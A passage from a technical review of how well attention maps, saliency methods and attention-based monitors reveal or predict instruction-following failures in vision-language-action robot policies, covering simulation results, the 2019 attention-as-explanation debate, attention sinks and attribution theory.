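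Darwish and colleagues set $q$ using only successful runs. For each one, they calculated the smallest $q$ that would have let the run finish, leaving that run out of the averages. They then picked a value high enough for about 95% of the runs. This is useful in practice because nobody has to collect and label failures to set $q$, although Darwish and colleagues did look at failed runs when they designed the monitor. The procedure targets a false-stop rate of about 5%, so a rate near that is expected, and the experiment tests how many failures the monitor catches at that rate.

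### What the monitor caught

The tests used ten simulated kitchen tasks and four policies that all succeeded on every task with the standard wording. Darwish and colleagues then gave each policy 130 paraphrased instructions. The objects always started in the same places and the simulator ran deterministically, so only the wording could turn a success into a failure. The last two columns of the table give the share of failures that simpler monitors caught under the same stopping rule and false-stop target.

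| Policy | Failures caught | Good runs stopped | Median time of stop | Caught from attention on named objects alone | Caught from movements alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 51% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 53% | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 40% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 82% | 100% |

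The full monitor caught 87 to 100% of failures and stopped 3 to 5% of good runs. The percentages for the better policies are based on very few failures. The monitor caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but one that catches only 76% in the long run would do the same about one time in twenty. The result for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, also depends on the calibration. Detection fell to 76% when Darwish and colleagues used the stricter procedure, with separate successful runs for the averages and for $q$.

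The monitor stopped π0.5, the policy that failed least often, 16 times, and 5 of those stops interrupted runs that would have succeeded. In some of the false stops that Darwish and colleagues examined, attention had moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the successful run used for comparison, and the monitor treated the early shift as a sign of failure.

In most of the failures that the monitor didn't catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Those runs are not misinterpretations, so a map of what the robot had understood shouldn't flag them. Darwish and colleagues don't sort the failures that the monitor did catch into misreadings and clumsy movements, so the 87 to 100% is a detection rate for failures of all kinds. The rate for misinterpretations alone could be higher or lower.

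The earliest possible stop is at 5 seconds, which is also π0.5's median. For the other three policies, the typical stop came about halfway through a 20-second run. Stops at these times are early enough to prevent much of the wrong handling, but perhaps too late to redirect the robot with a new instruction. Five seconds is 50 control steps in this simulator, and the policies in the two-bowl experiment had almost stopped following new instructions after 15 steps.

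All of these results come from simulation, and Darwish and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work. Detection fell by at most five percentage points when the objects' outlines came from a segmentation model instead of the simulator, as long as the gripper's outline still came from the simulator.

### How much of this a viewer could see

A person watching a heat map is more likely to check whether the object they named is bright than to compute time-warped distances. The attention share of the named objects roughly measures the same thing, and on its own it caught only 40 to 82% of failures, or about 61 of the 118 across all four policies. The full monitor caught 106 because it also uses information that is hard to take in by eye, such as which competing object is gaining attention and how a good run normally unfolds. When the monitor compared runs second by second, without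 allowing for differences in speed, it caught only 60% of UniVLA's failures instead of 96%.

The comparison with movement gives weaker support for showing maps to operators. Darwish and colleagues ran the same time-warping method on the robot's actions alone. This monitor caught 72% of failures on its worst policy, against 87% for the attention monitor, but most of the gap comes from OpenVLA, where the attention monitor caught about ten more failures. It caught one more on OpenVLA-OFT, one fewer on UniVLA, and the same number on π0.5. Operators can already see the arm move, and for three of these four policies there is little sign that attention adds information beyond that movement, at least for a monitor that has a good run to compare with.

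In one failed OpenVLA run, a viewer might have spotted the problem from the attention map. The instruction named a bowl and a drawer, but from the fourth second, attention on both vanished and attention on the plate dominated. In the successful run, attention on the bowl and drawer was rising at that point. The monitor stopped the robot at 5 seconds. Otherwise, the robot would have spent the remaining 15 seconds handling the wrong object.

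Darwish and colleagues got more direct evidence on misinterpretation from a second set of instructions, which combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. Human reviewers watched all four policies and found that none carried out any of the 87 instructions, including 24 that a language model had labelled as feasible. In 43 episodes, OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted one of its training tasks instead. In 23 episodes, it at least engaged with the named object that best matched the request. Early in those episodes, that object typically received 26% of the attention, compared with 6% in the others. In a random pair of episodes, one from each group, the object's share is higher in the episode where the robot engaged with it 79% of the time. Early attention therefore helps predict which object the robot will engage with, but an operator who relied on it alone would often be wrong.

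### Losing the place in an instruction

Some misreadings are more about order than objects. A robot told to go through a door, turn left and stop at a sofa may lose track of which step it is on. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, looked for signs of this in NaVILA, a policy that steers a robot through buildings. In a few of NaVILA's 1,024 attention heads, the attention linking camera frames to the instruction moves from the first words towards the last as the robot makes progress.

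Jeong and colleagues selected three such heads and measured how widely their attention was spread (its entropy). Their detector divides the current entropy by its average over the previous ten steps and raises an alarm if the ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. A ratio of 1 means no change, so the alarm can go off when attention merely stops getting sharper. A person would find that hard to notice, because the picture would stay the same.

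On two validation sets, the detector flagged 45% and 42% of the runs that left the route, with false alarms on 12% and 10% of normal runs. A simple rule that flags a robot when it stops making progress caught 25% and 30%, with about half as many false alarms. On a second collection with more complex instructions, the attention detector flagged only 33% to 36% of deviations. Even using the three most useful attention heads out of a thousand, it missed more than half of the deviations. The alarm is also slow, since NaVILA makes about 0.3 decisions a second on the real robot and nine steps therefore take half a minute.

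Jeong and colleagues count a run as off the route when the robot keeps moving away from its next waypoint, whatever the reason, so their figures include both misread instructions and other mistakes. They also observed the robot's attention but didn't alter it, so their results can't show whether the change in attention led to the wrong turn or merely accompanied it.

### Blocking and changing attention

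Shi and colleagues blocked chosen connections in π0.5 by setting their attention weights to zero in every layer, and then let the policy run. With nothing blocked, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of episodes, averaged over four LIBERO task groups. Success fell to 1.0% when the action tokens could no longer attend to the image, but was still 95.6% when they could no longer attend to the instruction. An action-to-image map of π0.5 therefore shows attention that the policy depends on, while a map over the instruction's words shows attention that barely affects its success on familiar tasks.

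OpenVLA depends much more on its text. Blocking attention from the action tokens to the text reduced success from 70.5% to zero, and blocking attention to the image reduced it to 23.4%. The text includes a fixed question around every instruction, so we can't conclude that the instruction itself was essential. Still, a display designed around π0.5 could leave out attention that matters in OpenVLA.

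Blocking the instruction's other route in π0.5, through the image tokens, cut success to 11.5% on LIBERO-Goal and to zero on the ten long tasks. But when Shi and colleagues also closed the direct route, by stopping the action tokens from attending to the text, success on the long tasks rose back to 71.5%. A likely reason is that the first block left the action tokens with text and image that no longer fitted together, a mismatch absent from the policy's training. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures caused by blocking with failures that occur naturally. The 71.5% also suggests that π0.5 can do many of these tasks from the scene alone, which fits the results of Jiang and colleagues.

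Successfully repairing attention would be better evidence than blocking it. Many kinds of damage can make a policy fail, but an adjustment to attention that makes it follow the instruction must have affected something relevant. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues try such a repair in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (2026), a separate paper from *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. According to Darwish and colleagues, they found that policies may carry out commands that contradict the scene, and they adjust attention without retraining the policy. If such an adjustment works, attention contributed to that kind of failure. An operator still might not have seen the problem on a map, because the relevant attention heads might be ones no display would pick out.

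*STAR* (2026) reports that the policies it examined become less sensitive to the task's objects in their last layers, close to the movement output. Carrying over some of the processing from earlier layers raised success without retraining. This intervention acts on the model's internal vectors rather than directly on its attention, so it leaves open whether the attention was at fault. The finding also suggests that a map drawn from the layers nearest the output may not show the target most clearly. In GR00T, the choice of layer also matters for mapping the instruction's words, since only every fourth layer takes in new information from the instruction.

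### Which misreadings leave a trace

A misreading is easiest to see when the policy attends to an object that the instruction doesn't mention, as in the run where the map highlighted the plate instead of the bowl and the drawer. The viewer only needs to know the instruction to spot this. But the highlight is a sign of a misreading only if it persists, because the policy also attends briefly to obstacles and to the next object in a sequence.

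Mistakes caused by habit are harder to spot. When the instruction named the barbecue sauce but π0.5 reached for the tomato sauce, its attention was where it would be on a normal tomato-sauce run. The map was not blurred or erratic, so a detector that looks for scattered attention would miss the mistake. An operator could still notice it by comparing the highlighted object with the instruction.

Misreadings of relative descriptions, such as "the middle bowl", should show up in attention in the same way, because a map can mark one bowl and not its neighbour. Nobody has tested this properly with the OGAM monitor. Darwish and colleagues excluded spatial descriptions and easily confused names from their paraphrases. This is a large gap, because relative references were the most common problem in the failures that Kwon and colleagues labelled.

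Other misreadings do not show up in an attention map. A map would have reassured the operator both when π0.5 reached for a moved bottle's old position and when the policy in the two-bowl experiment ignored a changed instruction.

Mistakes about the verb or the relation are probably the hardest to see in an attention map. OpenVLA often ignored both when it fell back on a training task, and instructions that named the plate tended to trigger "put the bowl on the plate". If the operator had asked for the bowl to go beside the plate, the map would correctly highlight the bowl and then the plate, and the mistake would show only when the robot put the bowl on the plate.

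## Do attention weights explain what a model did?

Darwish and colleagues' monitor predicted failures from attention, but it couldn't show that the attention caused them. Saying that a robot reached for the mug because it attended to the mug is a stronger, causal claim. Researchers in natural language processing debated this kind of claim in 2019, but they studied an older type of text classifier, so only some of their results apply to robot policies.

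### The dispute of 2019

The classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, usually in both directions, and produce a vector for each word (a hidden state) that also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a label. Researchers often shaded each word by its attention weight and presented the darkest words as the reason for the label.

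In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights used to explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much leaving each word out changed the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1, barely better than chance. The rankings by gradient and by leaving words out usually agreed with each other more than either did with the ranking by attention.

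Jain and Wallace concede that neither alternative is a gold standard and that unimportant words add noise to τ. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because τ between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent part with one that processed each word separately. The disagreement seems to arise when a hidden state contains information from many words and the heat map attributes all of it to one of them.

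Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction by altering only the weights and keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original, and often found some that were almost maximally different. For one negative film review, the classifier's output was 0.01 whether the weights emphasised "waste", as they originally did, or "was". However, shuffling changed the output a lot for medical notes that indicated diabetes, perhaps because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

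A two-word example shows how very different weights can produce the same output. In these classifiers, the hidden states serve as the value vectors. If "waste" and "was" have ended up with the same value vector $v$, then for any weight $a$ on "waste",

$$a\,v+(1-a)\,v=v$$

If two words have identical vectors, splitting attention between them 0.9 to 0.1 gives the same result as 0.1 to 0.9, although the two heat maps highlight different words. Many different sets of weights can also give the same result when the vectors differ, because the film reviews average 179 words and the output is a single number.

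Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention ranks hidden states by their effect on the output, whatever words those states came from. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the label changed. Removing the state with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts the label stayed the same. The unchanged labels don't necessarily count against attention. As Serrano and Smith note, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the topic.

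Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, starting with the highest, until the model's label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in some texts and more in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large as the second. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

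### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the results on agreement with other measures convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A model learns the components that compute its attention weights together with all its other components. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. In the two-word example, the model put its weight on "waste", even if putting it on "was" would have worked equally well.

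Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the whole model into account. The simplest is to make all the attention weights equal and see whether performance drops. On the diabetes notes, this lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.775 to 0.706. On a news-topic task, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention weights are a poor place to look for explanations when a model does just as well without them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two tasks on news and newsgroup posts.

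Another test measures how much attention weights vary by chance, by comparing the weights of the same model trained from eight random starting points. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between these models, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes are less surprising.

For the last two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that looks at every word in isolation. If the weights capture which words matter, they should help the simple model.

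| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights gave the best F1 score on three of the four tasks and practically tied on the fourth, which is good evidence that they were not arbitrary. But the alternative models also support Jain and Wallace. On the film reviews, one alternative model matched the original's F1 score even though its attention differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make anyone hesitate who is looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction in the attention weights.

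Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Attention weights can give a plausible account of what the model emphasised, but without further tests they are weak evidence of what the output depended on.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Later work narrowed down when attention is informative. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that weights track importance when the prediction needs attention, but not when attention only acts as a gate on a single sequence. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, similarly reports that weights agreed with importance measures on tasks that involve two sequences, such as comparing two sentences, but not on tasks with one. A robot that matches an instruction to an image seems closer to the two-sequence case, so its attention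 weights may be informative too, though the evidence comes from text.

Transformers make the mixing problem worse because every layer mixes information between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. By the upper layers, each word's position contains information from the whole sentence. Similarly, when an action token in a robot policy attends to the patch over the bowl, that patch may already carry information about the mug.

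Researchers still use attention as an explanation, and they sometimes test whether it is a good one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter in the dispute and tests its explanations by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights.

### Including the value vectors

The model multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. For example, if an action token gives the patch over the bowl a weight of 0.9 and the patch over the mug a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2, then the bowl patch contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the mug patch contributes one of length 0.2.

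| Patch | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution | Share of the two contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 31% |
| Mug | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 69% |

An attention map would highlight the bowl and reassure the operator, although the mug contributed more than twice as much. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product instead:

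$$\lVert a_j\,f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of position $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to measure how much an instruction's words contribute to a robot's movement, as described in the previous section.

Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, to measure how much each token contributes. They tested this on BERT, a language model whose attention often goes to punctuation and to a special token that separates passages. The separator had large weights but contributed little, because its vectors shrank as its weights grew (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. In a German-to-English translation model, the products also matched human judgments of which German word each English word corresponds to better than the weights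 alone did. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with the weights alone and 25.0% with the products.

The lengths of value vectors in BERT were typically within about 22% of the average for their head. Value weighting will therefore often change most of an attention map little and mainly reduce the few positions with large weights and short vectors.

The measure also ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet each gets a high score, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the final output. When applied layer by layer, the measure also doesn't trace information back to the original patch.

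### Rollout and gradient weighting

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, does trace attention back through the layers. A transformer adds the result of each attention step to what the position already contained, so rollout gives half the weight to the position itself and half to what it attended to. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

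where $A^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$ averaged over its heads and $I$ is the identity matrix.

In the first layer of a two-layer example, the bowl's position gives 0.9 of its attention to the mug's position and 0.1 to itself, while the mug's position and the action token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token gives 0.8 of its attention to the bowl's position and 0.2 to the mug's. After the halving, the action token draws 0.4 from the bowl's position and 0.1 from the mug's, and the bowl's position is 0.45 mug and 0.55 bowl. Rollout therefore gives the mug 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28 and the bowl 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. A map of the last layer gives the bowl four times as much weight as the mug, but rollout gives the mug more weight than the bowl.

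In Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, rollout raised the final layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. But on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, hardly better than the 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early positions in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text about images and found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

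Rollout leaves out the value vectors and everything the network does between attention steps. It also gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If one action token encodes both the arm's direction and the grip, rollout can't show that the mug influenced one and the bowl the other.

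*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that rollout can't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. To fix this, it combines a relevance score with gradients of the chosen output. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a simpler version that covers models combining images and text. Like the earlier formula, this version weights attention by gradients and drops negative products, but it accumulates the result through the layers instead of simply adding the layers up.

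The gradient brings the value vectors back in. If $g$ is the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to what the head produces, then

$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=g\cdot(a_j v_j)$$

This is the part of position $j$'s contribution that points in the direction the output responds to. In the bowl-and-mug table, suppose $g$ has length 1, the bowl's vector points along $g$, and the mug's vector is at right angles to it. The bowl then scores 0.09 and the mug 0. The bowl therefore scores higher than the mug under gradient weighting, as it did under raw attention, but it scored lower under value weighting.

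Gradient weighting still has the limits of gradient saliency, and dropping negative products causes a problem for robots. If $y$ is the arm's movement to the left, a patch that contributes to movement to the right has a negative product and disappears from the map, even when the arm moves right. Each direction would need a separate map.

None of these fixes solves the problem in the two-word example. If "bowl" and "mug" have the same value vector in an attention step, all three methods divide the credit between them according to their attention weights, even though how attention was split between the two words made no difference to that step's output.

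### Large weights on uninformative patches

The separator token in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no position has useful information for it. Weight placed on a position with a small value vector has little effect on the head's output.

Sinks also occur within images. *See What You Are Told* (2025) examined models that answer questions about pictures and found high attention on patches unrelated to the word being processed. The internal vectors of these patches had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the start-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models. Relevant patches lacked these extreme values, so software could use the values to filter out sinks before drawing a map.

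The size of the problem depends on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten vision-language models at the layer where sinks were strongest. Sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in seven models, and at most 12% in the other three. Two of the models share an image encoder but use different language models, and their sinks took 2% and 24%. The language model therefore seems to matter more than the image encoder, and a robot policy built on a different language model may need its own check.

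If a sink patch takes 60% of the attention, the mug 20% and the bowl 8%, a map scaled to its brightest point will show the mug at a third of full brightness, even though the mug gets half of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. It is worse if the sink happens to lie on the bowl, because the operator would then see the bowl light up whatever the instruction. Changing the instruction helps to detect this, but a bright spot that doesn't move could also mean that the policy isn't using the instruction. Value weighting can help to distinguish these cases, since a true sink contributes little to the output.

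The choice of layer also matters. In *SAGE* (2026), a vision-language model's early and final layers attended to almost the same image regions for three different prompts, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt. Averaging attention over all layers would dilute the part that depends on the prompt.

Some image encoders include register tokens, extra positions that absorb attention that would otherwise produce artefacts. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that robot policies typically discard these tokens after use. In encoders without them, a patch of plain background can serve a similar role and store information about the whole image. Attention to such a patch may be useful to the model, but the operator would see a heat map highlighting an empty piece of table.

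Attention weights are harder to interpret among the action tokens of robot policies. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the first and last action tokens in a planned stretch of movement attract high attention, and called them "radial action sinks". It also found that all the actions in such a stretch attend to the image and words in nearly the same way, so an attention map is unlikely to show a change of target partway through. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examined the first and last tokens in π0.5 and found that their high weights came from how the policy encodes position. Without the relevant position signals, attention became roughly uniform in the noisier rounds of refinement. But the tokens' value vectors were not inert, whereas a classic sink's would be. A token can therefore receive a high weight for reasons unrelated to its content and still affect the movement.

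### What an operator can infer from a high weight

If the mug is bright on an attention map, the operator can infer that the policy gave the mug's position a large share in at least some of its averages. They can't infer that the policy mistook the mug for the bowl, or that the arm would have gone elsewhere without the mug. A model's attention can also look innocuous without reflecting what drove its output.

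Low attention on the mug is only weak evidence that it didn't affect the model's action. Information about the mug may have reached the action tokens through other patches, or a small attention weight may have multiplied a large value vector. The blocking experiments in the previous section also showed that whole regions of attention in π0.5 can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

Attention can also fail to warn of an error, because it may look the same whether or not the model is about to make one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to it averaged 1.1% when the model broke the rule and 1.2% when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.6% in both, so a person looking at those maps would have had almost no way to tell which would happen.

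The bright mug is stronger evidence if earlier tests on the same policy showed that the bright spot moves when the instruction changes, and if the mug stays bright after the attention is weighted by values or gradients. Without these checks, the bright mug is a reason to watch the arm more closely, but not reason enough to stop a robot that is otherwise heading for the bowl.

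## Do saliency maps reflect what the model computed?

Saliency maps based on gradients measure an effect on the output, which attention weights do not. If such a map highlights the mug, that might seem to settle whether the mug drove the robot's movement. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, and it can be zero for an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

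$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave $x$ blank, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen with a robot policy. If the image already gives the policy strong evidence of where the bowl is, slightly changing the bowl's pixels may not affect the movement, but removing the bowl would.

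### Integrated gradients and the starting point

To avoid this failure, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of a signal, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

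With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the total change in the output, $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Changing the baseline changes the attribution. The output rises by only 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, so $x$ gets an attribution of 0.5. The output doesn't change from a baseline of 1, so $x$ gets 0. All three attributions are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline.

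Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for photographs. A black pixel then gets no attribution, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. Dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, but a black baseline would give a dark skin lesion almost no importance, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out. If the mug on the robot's table were black, the map could leave it blank even if it strongly influenced the arm.

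Choosing another baseline colour only moves the blind spot to that colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) therefore averages over many baselines from a dataset. The path can also cause problems, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), because a path that starts from an all-zero input passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

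Even with an agreed baseline, reasonable methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it limits the output along the whole path. SHAP, another popular method, is based on Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could change and give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also argued that a few basic requirements single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and offers four new sets of requirements that do single out the method.

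### Randomising the model

If a map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers. One test replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input. The other shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images.

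| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object stayed visible, signs were scrambled | Outline stayed visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the object |

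Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer, which makes the maps look cleaner. Combining it with Grad-CAM also produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that finds outlines without using a model. With such a method, even a network with random weights could produce a map that outlines the bowl.

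The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the maps' values. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 1 and 1 and average gradients 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4. The map is then 0, 0.5 and −0.4. If random weights change the gradients to −0.2, −0.6 and 0.3, the map becomes 0, −0.6 and 0.3. Both nonzero values have changed sign, but a display that ignores signs would highlight the same two pixels. In the large photo classifier that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, but not when they ignored them.

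In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the test's outcome also depends on the task. The test images mostly showed one centred object. Even an untrained network may respond more to that object than to the background, so its maps can resemble a trained network's even when the method is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld instead built tasks with several objects. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

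Their evidence is mainly example maps, but their tasks resemble a robot's table more closely than photographs of single objects do. On the table, the bowl, the plate and the mug appear together and the policy has to use the right one, so a method that failed the original test might still be informative there.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way the test scores similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index, multiplies a term for average brightness by

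$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is also near zero, and a method that drew random dots would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass too.

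Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when the weights of the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map would leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring parts of images and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

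These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But if a map of a particular image looks the same after every layer has been randomized, an operator can't use it to find out what the network learned to do with that image.

### When different models get the same attribution

An operator who sees a mug highlighted on a saliency map wants to know what would happen if the mug were different or absent. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't be relied on to answer questions like this. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

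Three simple functions show the problem. Each equals 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, so its attribution must be 1 by completeness.

| Function | Attribution at $x=2$, baseline 0 | Gradient at $x=2$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ | 1 | 0 | Output stays the same |
| $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

The attribution depends on the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show what the function does near $x=2$. The gradient does, at least for a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always distinguish an input that matters from one that doesn't if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

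The theorem requires two conditions. First, inputs must be able to vary continuously around their current values, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes one is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with almost any simple behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour then satisfies

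$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the rule has to decide whether the output depends on the mug. Its sensitivity is how often it correctly detects dependence, and its specificity is how often it correctly rules dependence out, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. If the rule's guaranteed sensitivity is 80%, its guaranteed specificity is at most 20%. Ignoring the map and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

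This worst-case result means that the attribution alone can't guarantee better than guessing, but some maps of trained networks could still be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

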